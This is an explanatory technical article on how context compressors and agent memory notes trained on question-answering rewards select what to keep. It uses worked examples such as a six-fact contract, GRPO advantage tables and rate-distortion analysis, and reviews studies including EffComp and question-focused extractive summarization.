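# Context compressors and agent memory trained on question-answering success: what they keep and what is lost on reuse

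## Compressed contexts, memory notes and the question-answering reward

A language model answers from its context, which is the text it can refer to while it produces output, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A context compressor replaces that text with something smaller, such as a few of the original sentences or a set of numerical vectors. Agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a long task step by step, often do something similar by writing notes as they read and working from the notes later. The component that produces the shortened version is called the writer, or compressor, and the model that works from it is called the reader. The shortened version is the compressed context, and its maximum size is the budget.

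Nobody has a direct measure of how good a compressed context is, so many developers train the model that writes it on a test that is easy to run. They give the compressed context to a reader model, ask it questions about the original, and reward the writer when the answers are correct.

### Why models work from less than they have read

Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can handle at once. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of 1 million tokens for the September 2026 model, enough for several long novels. Agents still fill windows quickly. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial, He (2026) gave an agent eight review documents on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. By the agent's fifth request, its context held 335,279 tokens, 96.3% of them from file contents. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped after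 the third request.

Longer inputs also cost more money and use more memory. The first pass over the input takes longer as the input grows, and the KV cache, which stores the keys and values the model uses to look back at earlier text, gets larger (Gou, 2026, *From Long Context to Selective Memory*). At a hundred thousand tokens, the cache takes up more accelerator memory than the model's weights, though the length at which this happens varies by model (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026, *What to Keep, What to Forget*). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, at which a request the size of He's last one would cost about $2.68. Text the provider has already cached costs a fortieth of that price, so saving money is a weaker reason to shorten a history that stays the same from one request to the next.

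Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* says that recall gets worse as the token count rises, an effect known as context rot. Shortening a context can therefore also improve accuracy, even when the full text fits in the window.

Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* said that customers no longer needed lossy summaries, but the company's developer guide still recommends automatic summarization for conversations that regularly approach the limit. A larger window delays reaching the context limit but doesn't reduce cost or context rot.

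Summaries lose information. When He let the system summarize the same research task partway through, a 2,783-token summary replaced everything the agent had read. A text search of the summary for six details found all three central facts but none of the three values from appendix tables. This was one run, and a search for a string such as "18" can succeed by accident, but this is the pattern to expect from a general-purpose summary. Training on questions is meant to make the choice of what to keep less haphazard.

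### Four forms of compressed context

The simplest compressed context is the original text with some words deleted. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, give the example of a 45-word story about a man named Brown who needs to roll a six to win at dice and rolls a one. The compressor cuts it to 25 words, starting "a game of dice. requires Brown roll a six", which is ungrammatical but still usable by a model. They define the compression ratio as one minus the compressed length divided by the original length, which is about 0.44 here. Other researchers report the two lengths as a ratio, and 1:16 in their notation would be 0.94 by Zhang's definition. Some compressors of this kind paraphrase the text instead of deleting words.

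Soft tokens are learned vectors that stand in for text at the model's input. An ordinary token's vector comes from a fixed table, but a soft token can be any vector, so one can represent many words. Gist tokens and memory tokens are variants of soft tokens. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) uses a writer model of 0.6 billion parameters to turn each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one soft token, and a reader model of 4 billion parameters that takes the soft tokens in place of the text.

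KV cache reduction compresses the model's internal cache. The model processes the whole text and builds its cache, and then the compressor discards entries, usually by a fixed rule such as keeping those that have received the most attention so far. Many of these methods need the full pass before they can discard anything, so the saving comes only afterwards. A few systems train a compact cache instead of pruning a full one.

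Memory notes are ordinary language that an agent writes and revises while it reads, for use once the original is out of view. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the life of such a memory into formation, evolution (merging entries, resolving conflicts and dropping entries that look useless) and retrieval. MemAgent, Memory-R1 and Mem-α all train agents to write this kind of note. Early omissions are serious because notes build up over time. If page 300 shows that a detail on page 3 mattered, the agent can't recover that detail unless it wrote it down or can reopen the source.

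Any model, including a closed commercial one, can use text and notes, and a person can check them for gaps. Soft tokens and reduced caches require access to the model's internals, and people can't read them, so *AGORA* (2026), a compressor for agents built on closed models, excludes both.

### One training step

Suppose the document is an 8,000-token article on the climate of the Indian Ocean and the budget is 200 tokens. The writer reads the article and produces a compressed context within that budget. The reader gets the compressed context, but not the article, and answers the training question "What brings the summer rains?" A scoring rule compares its answer with a reference answer. Training then uses the score to update the writer's parameters, making compressed contexts that led to good answers more likely and others less likely. This process repeats over many documents and questions.

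Colaco and Lahjouji write the whole arrangement as one optimization problem. Let H be the original material, C the writer, Z = C(H) the compressed context, B the budget, Q a question, Y its correct answer and U the reader. The aim is to choose the writer that minimizes

average of loss( U(C(H), Q), Y ), subject to size(Z) ≤ B.

The average runs over whatever questions the training supplies, so those questions settle what earns a place in the budget.

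How the writer is trained depends on the form of the compressed context. With soft tokens, every step from the writer's parameters to the reader's output is differentiable, so training can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which each number in each vector should move to make the correct answer more probable. The gradient passes back through the reader to the writer, whether or not the reader is also being trained. Li and colleagues first trained a small adapter between the two models, then the writer with the reader frozen, then both together, and finally fine-tuned both on instructions, long-document questions and agent transcripts. Most of their training signal came from predicting the ordinary text that follows compressed passages rather than from answer scores, and they added a task in which the reader had to reproduce the original passage. A version trained only on question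 answering has the reader predict the reference answer instead of the text that follows.

Gradients can't pass through text so directly, because a tiny change in a parameter either leaves the chosen word the same or replaces it with another, so there is no slope to follow. With reinforcement learning, the writer instead produces several compressed contexts for the same document, the reader answers from each, and the update favours those that scored best. Training needs only the scores, so the reader can be a model behind a paid interface. But a score is one number for a whole page of notes, which is much less detailed than a gradient's separate correction for every number in every vector.

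Many compressors use neither route. LLMLingua-2, one of the methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, was trained on examples that GPT-4 had shortened, and attention-based cache pruning often involves no training.

### Exact match, token F1 and GRPO

The two usual answer scores, exact match and token F1, go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset of over 100,000 questions. Exact match is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For example, suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer is "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words, and the answer has two of them. Precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, is 1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, is 0.5. F1 is twice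 their product divided by their sum, or 0.67, while exact match is 0. Such near misses are common even among people, who scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on SQuAD's test questions.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, turns scores into updates by comparing attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

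Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are four compressed contexts of the Indian Ocean article, each with the answer the reader gave from it.

| Attempt | Reader's answer | Exact match | Advantage | Token F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | movement of the monsoon trough | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.35 |
| 2 | monsoon trough | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | +0.58 |
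| 3 | trade winds | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.96 |
| 4 | no answer | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.96 |

The choice of score changes what the writer learns. The second attempt's compressed context held most of what the question needed, but training on exact match discourages it as strongly as the two failures, while training on token F1 reinforces it.

With an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so the sentence that made the answer possible gets the same credit as the padding around it. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the writer. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 attempts per question.

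If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantage to zero, so the reward from that group does not train the writer. One variant of GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, but equal rewards still give zero advantage, as *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes. *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and samples new questions until the batch is full. In its training runs on mathematics problems, the share of questions that the model always got right kept rising, so the training signal shrinks as the model improves.

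A compressor might preserve only the phrase that answers the question in one attempt and a fair account of the whole article in another. Both attempts earn the same reward if the reader answers correctly from each.

### Three choices that separate the systems

Systems that share this basic loop still differ in ways that affect reuse, meaning any later use of the compressed context, or of the trained writer, on questions or tasks outside its training. An important difference is whether the writer sees the question before compressing (question-aware) or has to finish before any question arrives (question-agnostic). Suppose a document contains 1,024 unrelated yes-or-no facts, one of which will be asked about. A question-aware writer needs to keep only one bit, while a question-agnostic writer needs to keep all 1,024 to be sure of answering. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that not knowing the question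 adds roughly as many bits as the question's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify which question was asked. That would be 10 bits here, far fewer than the 1,023 extra bits these unrelated facts require.

The measured gap between compressors that see the question and those that don't varies widely across tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the question-aware LongLLMLingua scored 0.582 on a set of artificial long-context tasks, against 0.128 for LLMLingua, the method it extends. On questions over several documents, LongLLMLingua scored 0.334 and LLMLingua 0.319. LongLLMLingua also reorders documents, so seeing the question may not explain all of the difference. A context compressed for one question may be of little use for the next, a limit that Li and colleagues point out for question-aware caches.

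Developers also choose whether to freeze the reader or train it. With a frozen reader, any rise in the score has to come from the writer. When both are trained, the reader may be adapting to that writer's output, and the compressed context could then work less well for a different reader. However, Li and colleagues found in early experiments that soft-token systems did substantially worse with a fully frozen reader. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the answering model frozen while the note-writing model trains, and also trains the answering model on its own task.

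The last choice is where the training questions come from. People may have written them for a benchmark, a language model may generate them from the documents, or training may partly replace them with another task, such as reproducing the original text. Yan and colleagues used 152 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, with exact match as the reward. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others require combining several facts or working out when something happened. Training on such questions can teach a writer to keep names, dates and events, but the writer gets no reward for keeping the exact wording of a contract clause.

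## Why the training questions decide what is kept

Under a question-answering reward, the value of keeping a fact depends on how often the training questions need it. When space is short, a well-trained model keeps the facts needed most often and leaves out the others, even if they might matter a lot to someone else later.

### What a fact is worth to the writer

Let S be the compressed context. If training rewards correct answers and charges for length, the writer's objective is

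J(S) = Σ p(q) × score(q, S) − λ × length(S).

Here p(q) is the share of training questions that are question q, score(q, S) is the reader's expected score on q when it works from S, and λ is the price of one token, measured in units of score. Adding a fact to S raises the first term if some question needs the fact and the reader couldn't have answered without it. It also raises the length charge. The fact is worth keeping when

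(chance that a question asks about it) × (gain in answer accuracy from having it) > (its token cost) × (price of a token).

Few systems explicitly penalize the length of what they store, though the note-writing agent Mem-α does. A fixed token budget has much the same effect, because a token used for one fact is unavailable for another.

A fact adds nothing to the training reward if no training question asks about it, or if the reader can guess the answer without it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured guessing by giving readers the questions with an empty memory. On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice benchmark about users' changing preferences, DeepSeek Flash scored 0.457 with no history and 0.626 with the full history. On LongMemEval-S, which asks about long chat histories, the two scores were 0.080 and 0.668. Notes can therefore add much less on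 PersonaMem, and a model trained there to write notes would get little reward for much of what it wrote down.

The gain from storing a fact also depends on what else is in the memory. *MEMAUDIT* (Bhargava and Barrento, 2026) treats memory writing as a knapsack problem, in which the writer fills a limited space with the most valuable combination of items. Each candidate note takes up some of that space and covers certain pieces of evidence, which are weighted according to the future questions that need them. A second note covering the same evidence adds little or nothing.

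Ranking notes by value per token is unreliable when only one version of each event can be stored, such as the raw text, a short fact or a summary, as in the paper's main setup. Suppose a one-token fragment is worth 0.02 and a 20-token note on the same event is worth 0.3. The fragment has the higher value per token, 0.02 against 0.015, but choosing it rules out the more valuable note. In the paper's generated test cases, a rule of this kind reached only 26% to 36% of the best possible value under tight token limits.

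Questions that need two facts cause the opposite problem, because either fact alone may add nothing. For example, answering "Can we still leave before the contract renews?" requires both the renewal date and the notice period. The writer can use the inequality to decide whether to add one item to a given memory, but finding the best memory requires comparing combinations of items.

### A contract with six facts

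Suppose a contract contains six facts that take 20 tokens each, and the compressed context can hold only 60 tokens. The reader answers a question correctly if the relevant fact is in the compressed context and scores zero otherwise. The training questions come from people who pay invoices and keep calendars. Later, someone uses the same compressed context for a risk review.

| Fact | Weight in training | Weight in risk review | Equal mix |
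|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Annual fee | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2. Start date | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3. Notice period | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 4. Automatic renewal | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 5. Liability cap | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 6. Indemnity | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The best memory for the training questions holds facts 1, 2 and 3. It scores 0.9 on those questions but 0.1 on the risk review, where only the notice period helps of the three. Any penalty between 0.005 and 0.01 per token selects the same facts as the 60-token limit. At 0.008, for example, a fact must add more than 0.16 to the training score to be kept, which the first three do and the automatic renewal doesn't.

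Training on an equal mix of the two question sets keeps facts 1, 4 and 5. The score on the original questions falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the score on the review rises from 0.1 to 0.7. No choice of three facts scores above 0.5 on both, so better training can't remove this trade-off at this budget. A larger memory can, since 100 tokens would hold the first five facts and score 1.0 on the original questions and 0.8 on the review.

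The developer also has to choose a mix of training questions or plan for the worst case. Lin and colleagues give a small example in which one memory stores fact A, another stores fact B, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. If a later question asks about A with probability p, and otherwise about B, the first memory has an error rate of (1 − p)/2 and the second has an error rate of p/2. A developer who knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8 can't tell which memory is better, because the second memory's error rate is 0.3 lower than the first's at p = 0.2 and 0.3 higher at p = 0.8.

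The reader's guesses can also change what is kept. Suppose the reader, given no notice period, answers "30 days" and is right for 60% of contracts. Storing the notice period then improves the score on that question by only 0.4 on average, so it is worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, less than the 0.1 for automatic renewal. Storing automatic renewal instead raises the average training score from 0.90 to 0.92. But the reader then gets the notice period wrong for every contract with an unusual one, where a mistake is most likely to matter. A more careful writer would record the notice period only when it differs from the usual 30 days.

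Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind for any optimizer with limited resources whose objective covers only some of the things its designer cares about. If the optimization settles at a fixed point, everything the objective omits ends up at its minimum. This is because if any resources were still going to an omitted item, moving them to an included one would raise the objective, so the optimization could not have settled there. In the contract, the liability cap is an omitted item.

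The theorem assumes that more of a listed item always helps, but once the reader gets every training question right, extra tokens don't raise the answer score. The result therefore need not apply to a writer with room to spare.

### Rate, distortion and the price of a token

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that asks how short a description can be for a given amount of error. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, apply it to compressors that produce text for a fixed reader. Let X be the original prompt, M the compressed one, Q the question and Y the correct answer. They define

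rate = average of length(M) / length(X),

distortion = average of d(Y, reader's output given M and Q).

The function d can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or log loss, which grows as the reader gives the correct answer a lower probability. The distortion-rate function D*(R) is the lowest distortion any compressor can reach with a rate of at most R. A question-agnostic compressor chooses M from X alone, while a question-aware one also uses Q.

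The set of possible compressors is enormous, but rate and distortion are both linear in the probabilities with which a compressor picks each M. That makes the search for the best compressor a linear program, which has an equivalent "dual" form:

D*(R) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λR + Σₓ minₘ [ D(x, m) + λ R(x, m) ] }.

D(x, m) and R(x, m) are the distortion (error) and rate (length) that result from replacing prompt x with m, weighted by how common x is. For a given λ, the best compressor chooses the short version m of each prompt separately to minimize D(x, m) + λR(x, m). This is the retention condition applied to whole compressed prompts. λ is the weight on length, and the limit on average rate determines its value.

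In the question-agnostic version, D(x, m) is an average over a distribution of questions that might follow. So even a perfect question-agnostic compressor is perfect only for that distribution.

Nagle and colleagues compared real compressors with the limit on strings of four to ten binary digits, which are short enough for the limit to be calculated exactly. They used seven questions, such as how many 1s a string contains or whether it is a palindrome. They fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model on the task, then froze it and used it as the reader. Most existing methods fell far short of the limit, and using the question during compression helped considerably. Only their own method, Adaptive QuerySelect, beat the best possible question-agnostic compressor. It uses the question and also varies the length of its output, so it can spend more tokens on harder cases. Their fixed-rate version, QuerySelect,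 also uses the question but did not beat that compressor, so access to the question can't explain the whole gain.

Some question-agnostic methods did well on one of the seven questions. These methods keep the tokens to which a language model assigns the lowest probability. In these strings, those tokens are the places where a run of 0s changes to 1s or the reverse, and that question happened to depend on them. A compressor can therefore keep what a type of question needs without being trained on it.

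Nagle and colleagues also tested ten short English prompts with four questions each. The best question-aware compression gave much lower distortion than the full prompt with about 70% fewer tokens, and the best question-agnostic compression did so with about 40% fewer. The set is tiny, and they found these optima by testing possible deletions against reference answers, which a compressor in actual use would not have. The practical methods performed well below both optima.

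### Fitting one question and learning a set of questions

Training on questions can narrow a compressed context in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

The first kind of loss happens when the writer sees the question before compressing. If the question is "What is the annual fee?", that question has probability 1 and all others have probability 0, so keeping a single 20-token fact is enough. The result is useless for a question about the start date, even though the training set is full of questions about start dates. The writer can still find start dates, so compressing the contract again with the new question would fix the problem. A later section covers measurements of this kind of reuse in caches.

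Second, the writer learns which kinds of fact the training questions ask for. If they ask about fees and dates, it learns to look for those. It still does so when it compresses a text before any question arrives. It may also do so when it compresses the text again for an unfamiliar kind of question, because training never rewarded it for finding, say, the clauses that expose a company to losses. Compressing again doesn't fix this, so the writer needs different training.

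Each effect can be measured by counting the contracts that a memory has to tell apart. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proves that, for a given question, several histories can share one memory state exactly when a single action is close to optimal for all of them. Two contracts with the same fee but different liability caps can share a state if the question is about the fee. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) extends the count beyond a single question, grouping histories together if they call for identical responses to every allowed future input.

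Suppose each of the six facts in the contract has two possible values, which makes 64 possible contracts. A question about the fee divides them into 2 groups, so 1 bit of memory is enough to answer it. The training questions together depend on four facts and divide the contracts into 16 groups, which takes 4 bits. The risk review also needs the other two facts, so supporting it as well means distinguishing all 64 contracts, which takes 6 bits. Compressing for one known question instead of all the training questions reduces the memory from 4 bits to 1, and dropping the facts that no training question uses reduces it from 6 bits to 4.

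*AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found the second effect in an agent whose weights never changed. The agent took notes on ten weeks of conversations with six recurring people. The user wanted different things remembered about each person, such as a manager's final decisions or a colleague's technical conclusions. Each week the agent answered ten questions, received corrections, and then rewrote a plain-language policy that guided its later notes. In one version of the experiment, the corrections never stated what the user wanted remembered, so the agent had to work it out from the questions and answers.

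In that version, the agent's later notes contained 92.3% of the facts the user wanted, compared with 86.6% for Mem0, a similar system without the policy. They left out 18.1% of the distractors (related facts the user didn't want), compared with 10.2% for Mem0. The questions changed what the agent wrote, but its notes still included most of the distractors.

The policy was also unreliable, with 37.1% of its substantive changes moving towards what the user wanted and 46.1% moving away. AdaMem's writing step has no length limit, so the agent never had to drop one fact to make room for another. Training a writer's weights under a tight length limit could produce much stronger selection, and these figures are not an estimate of that effect.

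### When unasked facts survive

The argument holds only when facts compete for space. With 80 tokens, the contract writer can fit all four facts needed to answer the training questions, and the remaining tokens don't affect its training score. If training doesn't penalize length, including the liability cap earns the same reward as including a line of padding, so what fills the remaining space depends on what the writer tended to write before training.

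*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) reports that asking a compressor for three, six or nine sentences made no difference to accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances. Three sentences seem to have held most of the useful information the compressor could supply, which left room for other information in the longer versions. A penalty on length would remove that room. The experiment didn't check what the other information was.

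Some content is also useful for many tasks at once. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) works out how much memory it takes to serve every task that ignores the same differences between inputs. Its simplest example is a sequence of coin flips. Recording 1,000 flips in order takes 1,000 bits. If every future task ignores the order, the number of heads is enough, and it fits in 10 bits. A reader can work out from that number whether heads were in the majority, whether their count was even and whether there were more than 600, but not how the first flip landed.

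An image compressor trained on the same idea stored ImageNet pictures in less than a thousandth of the space JPEG needed, without reducing classification accuracy. It had not been trained on any of the eight test datasets. Training on questions can also transfer to a new task if that task needs the same facts. For example, knowing which company is the supplier and which is the customer helps answer questions about both fees and liability. A narrow set of training questions does less damage when most questions about a document depend on a few facts like this.

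Short training may preserve much of the writer's earlier behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given outputs. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. Of the many solutions to the new task, it tended to find ones close to the original model. A writer that starts out producing balanced summaries might therefore learn to answer the training questions while still mentioning most of what it used to. GRPO also stops changing the writer once all its attempts score the same. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss of abilities across tasks, and their result may not carry over to individual facts in a set of notes, particularly after long training on a tight budget.

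The value of a fact also changes if the reader can go back to the source. Lin and colleagues describe an archive with four addresses, each holding one random bit, and a question about the bit at one of them. A note that gives only the right address contains no information about the answer, yet if the agent can look up one address, the note cuts its error rate from 3/8 to zero. A few tokens such as "liability: see clause 14" could keep a fact recoverable in a fraction of the space needed to store it. In Lin and colleagues' tests on LongMemEval-S, adding passages retrieved from the original history to a set of notes raised DeepSeek's score from 0.388 to 0.598. But training doesn't reward a writer for leaving such pointers unless its reader can follow them.

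### A test at equal length

A low score on a new task doesn't show that training made the writer worse. The task may simply be harder, or any compressed context of that size might have failed. Separating these explanations requires testing the same writer before and after training, on both the training type of question and the new task, with compressed contexts of the same length. The reader's score with the full text provides a reference for each task.

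For the contract, suppose the untrained writer tends to keep the fee, the notice period and the liability cap.

| What the reader gets | Training questions | Risk review |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer, 60 tokens | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trained writer, 60 tokens | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Full contract | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training raised the score on its own questions by 0.3 and lowered the review score by 0.4. If the review score had instead risen by less than 0.3, to 0.6 for instance, the trained writer would have specialized but still been the better choice for both jobs. Only a review score below the untrained writer's shows that training removed something useful.

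The trained and untrained writers have to be compared at the same output length. If the trained writer used 100 tokens and kept the first five facts, it would score 1.0 and 0.8, and training would appear to have helped everywhere, but much of that improvement would come from the extra 40 tokens.

Lin and colleagues' experiments are a good model for the reference scores. They tested the same readers with an empty memory, with notes written without sight of the questions, and with the full history. With DeepSeek as the reader, the notes scored about the same on LoCoMo (0.397) and LongMemEval-S (0.388). But they closed 63% of the gap between the empty-memory and full-history scores on LoCoMo, and only 52% on LongMemEval-S. The full-history score isn't a strict upper limit, since notes combined with retrieved passages scored 0.552 on LoCoMo, compared with 0.535 for the full history.

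The reader and its instructions need to stay the same across comparisons. In one comparison on LoCoMo, DeepSeek scored 0.090 lower with the full history than with retrieved passages when the instructions asked for a structured answer with sources, but 0.011 higher when they asked for a short phrase. The evidence was the same under both sets of instructions. Checking the compressed context directly also helps to distinguish missing facts from those the reader overlooked. Bhargava and Barrento do this by scoring stored notes before any reader sees them.

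A question-aware writer should be tested on the new task in two ways. In the first, the reader gets the context compressed for an old question, so the score reflects both the narrowing to that question and the narrowing learned from the training set. In the second, the writer compresses the document again for the new question, so the score reflects only the narrowing learned from the training set. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) carries out part of this design by changing the source of the training questions while keeping the architecture, algorithm and settings fixed.

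## Extractive summarizers and prompt compressors rewarded for correct answers

Researchers were training summarizers on question answering several years before prompt compression became common, though those summaries were for people. An extractive summarizer copies passages out of a document, so it needs examples of which words to copy. Human-written abstracts are a poor guide because they often use words that the article doesn't contain. Arumae and Liu (2018) addressed this in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* by turning the abstracts into questions.

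### Questions made from human abstracts

Arumae and Liu used CNN articles averaging about 30 sentences, each with a human abstract of three or four. They blanked out one word in each sentence of the abstract, which gave questions such as "The first vials of an ____ vaccine should land in Liberia Friday". The writer chose words from the article without seeing any question, and a small neural network tried to fill the blanks from those words alone. The reward had four terms:

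R = answers + γ × overlap − α × switches − β × length error.

The first term is the average log-probability the reader gives the correct answers. Overlap is the share of the abstract's two-word sequences that also appear in the extract. Switches is the number of times the writer changes between keeping and dropping words, so the penalty favours unbroken phrases. Length error is the difference between the extract's length and a target, here 40% of the input, which is at most 100 words long.

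The two versions of the system scored 11.5 and 11.6 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with the human abstract. The best earlier system scored 10.9.

Because the questions come from the abstracts, the people who wrote the abstracts determine what the summarizer is rewarded for keeping. Arumae and Liu say that if a sentence of the abstract yields no question, the summary will leave its content out. In one of their examples, a report on the Grand National horse race opens with the record-breaking jockey AP McCoy, who didn't win. The abstract covers only the winning horse and its rider, so keeping McCoy could not earn a reward. The system's extract still kept the phrase about him, so the questions influenced the selection without fully controlling it.

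Asking more questions per article made little difference. ROUGE-2 on the validation set was 11.2 with one question and 10.8 with five. The paper suggests this may be because taking a 40-word extract from 100 words leaves little room for different selections.

A follow-up the next year, *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019), set a harder task, in which the summarizer saw 400 words, kept about 60 and was tested on up to ten questions. Training with questions about named entities raised ROUGE-1, the single-word version of the score, from 16.4 to 27.4 on CNN articles, still below the 28.8 from copying the first three sentences. The questions can't explain the whole rise, because the comparison system used no reinforcement learning and the new reward also favored words shared with the abstract, which is close to what ROUGE-1 measures.

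They also checked how often the reader could guess the answers. With no text, it correctly filled 15.8% of the named-entity blanks, and with only the article's words that also appear in the abstract, it filled 54.0%. For blanks that hid a sentence's root word, usually its main verb, the figures were 34.9% and 44.9%. Including a fact raises the question-answering reward only if it improves the reader's answers, so the writer had much less room to increase that reward on the verb questions. Yet on Daily Mail articles, the system trained on verb questions had a higher ROUGE-1 than the one trained on named-entity questions, 26.9 against 25.7, which also suggests that the other reward terms accounted for much of the performance.

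Human readers answered 62.3% of fill-in-the-blank questions correctly with highlights from the entity-trained system, 53.7% with highlights from the system trained without questions, and 87.3% with the human abstract. Each kind of summary covered only 20 articles. The questions also came from human abstracts, as in training, so the test didn't measure what a reader with other interests would have missed.

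### Questions made from the article itself

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) generated questions from the source article instead of the human-written abstract. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD then answered them from the system's summary. The reward combined two scores for these answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest word sequence the summary shares with the abstract. The answer scores were token F1 and confidence, the probability the model gave to the true answer.

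One version weighted ROUGE-L, confidence and F1 equally. The other took its weights from a regression on human ratings of earlier summaries, which gave 0.86 to ROUGE-L, 2.27 to confidence and 0.64 to F1. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 news articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Reward added to the baseline summarizer | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L only | 2.14 | 5.48 |
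| Equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Learned weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human-written summary | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Both question-based rewards made the summaries more relevant. The difference in readability between the two was statistically significant, but the small difference in relevance was not. Equal weighting gives ROUGE-L more influence, and ROUGE-L alone produced summaries that began sensibly and drifted into nonsense, even though they had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores in the experiment.

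Because these questions need no human summary, Scialom and colleagues could train on more articles. When half of the training texts were social media posts, relevance on news barely changed, from 6.21 to 6.26. When that half came from the news collection's validation set, relevance rose to 6.75. The reward formula for the added texts was the same in both cases, so the improvement in relevance depended on which documents the questions came from.

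### How EffComp selects sentences

Recent prompt compressors replace the small answering network with a large language model. *Less Is More* (2025), for example, computes its reward as a weighted sum of exact match and token F1 on a frozen reader's answers. *EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward to train a question-aware compressor that can only select sentences.

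EffComp starts from 30 Wikipedia documents retrieved for a question. An off-the-shelf ranking model keeps the ten most relevant. A second model, with about 149 million parameters, reads the question together with every remaining sentence and selects which sentences to keep. The reader model gets the selected sentences in order.

The selector first learns to keep any sentence that contains the answer string. That isn't enough for questions that need two facts. To name the director of a film in which a certain actor appeared, the reader also needs the sentence that links the actor to the film. So a second phase rewards the selector for the reader's answers:

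reward if correct = α + (1 − α)(1 − τ),

reward if wrong = −(1 − α)(1 − τ).

Here τ is the share of the retrieved text that the selector keeps, and α is 0.95. The reward is 0.995 for a correct answer from 10% of the text, 0.98 for a correct answer from 40%, and −0.045 for a wrong answer from 10%.

GRPO magnifies the small reward for brevity. Suppose four attempts all lead to correct answers and keep 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the text. Their rewards differ by at most 0.015, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. They would be the same if the differences in reward were a hundred times larger. With a plain correctness reward, the selector would have learned nothing from this group. EffComp's reward still trains it to remove sentences when every answer is correct, so it is likely to keep little that the question doesn't need.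 If all the attempts fail, the longest one gets the highest advantage.

After each round of reinforcement learning, the selector also trains to imitate the best selection found so far for each question. In HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several facts to answer, annotators marked the necessary sentences. The selector recovered 91% of these sentences when trained with both phases, and 76% with reinforcement learning alone.

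Tungsununtham and colleagues also dropped training questions that the reader, Gemma-2-9B, could answer with no documents, since these would teach the selector to discard everything. They dropped questions the reader got wrong even with all the candidate sentences. After these and a length filter, about 20,000 of HotpotQA's 90,000 training questions remained. The selector was therefore trained only on questions that Gemma-2-9B couldn't answer without documents, but its extracts still worked for other readers. On 500 HotpotQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.0% with the extracts and 28.0% with all 30 documents, while GPT-4o mini scored 35.0% with the extracts and 35.8% with all the documents.

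### New question sets and a new task

Tungsununtham and colleagues tested generalization by comparing a selector trained only on HotpotQA with selectors trained on each of three other datasets. The table gives the compression ratio (original length divided by compressed length) and Gemma-2-9B's accuracy.

| Test questions | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on HotpotQA | All 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
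| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 30.3×, 25.4% | 19.4×, 25.0% | 29.1% |
| Natural Questions | 36.4×, 29.5% | 14.1×, 29.0% | 30.1% |
| TriviaQA | 59.5×, 80.1% | 49.6×, 79.5% | 77.4% |

Accuracy falls by at most 0.6 points, which the authors take as evidence that the selection strategy generalizes. But the transferred selector also keeps more text, about 2.6 times as much on Natural Questions. The extra sentences may account for some of the stable accuracy, so these figures can't show how much worse the transferred selector is at choosing sentences.

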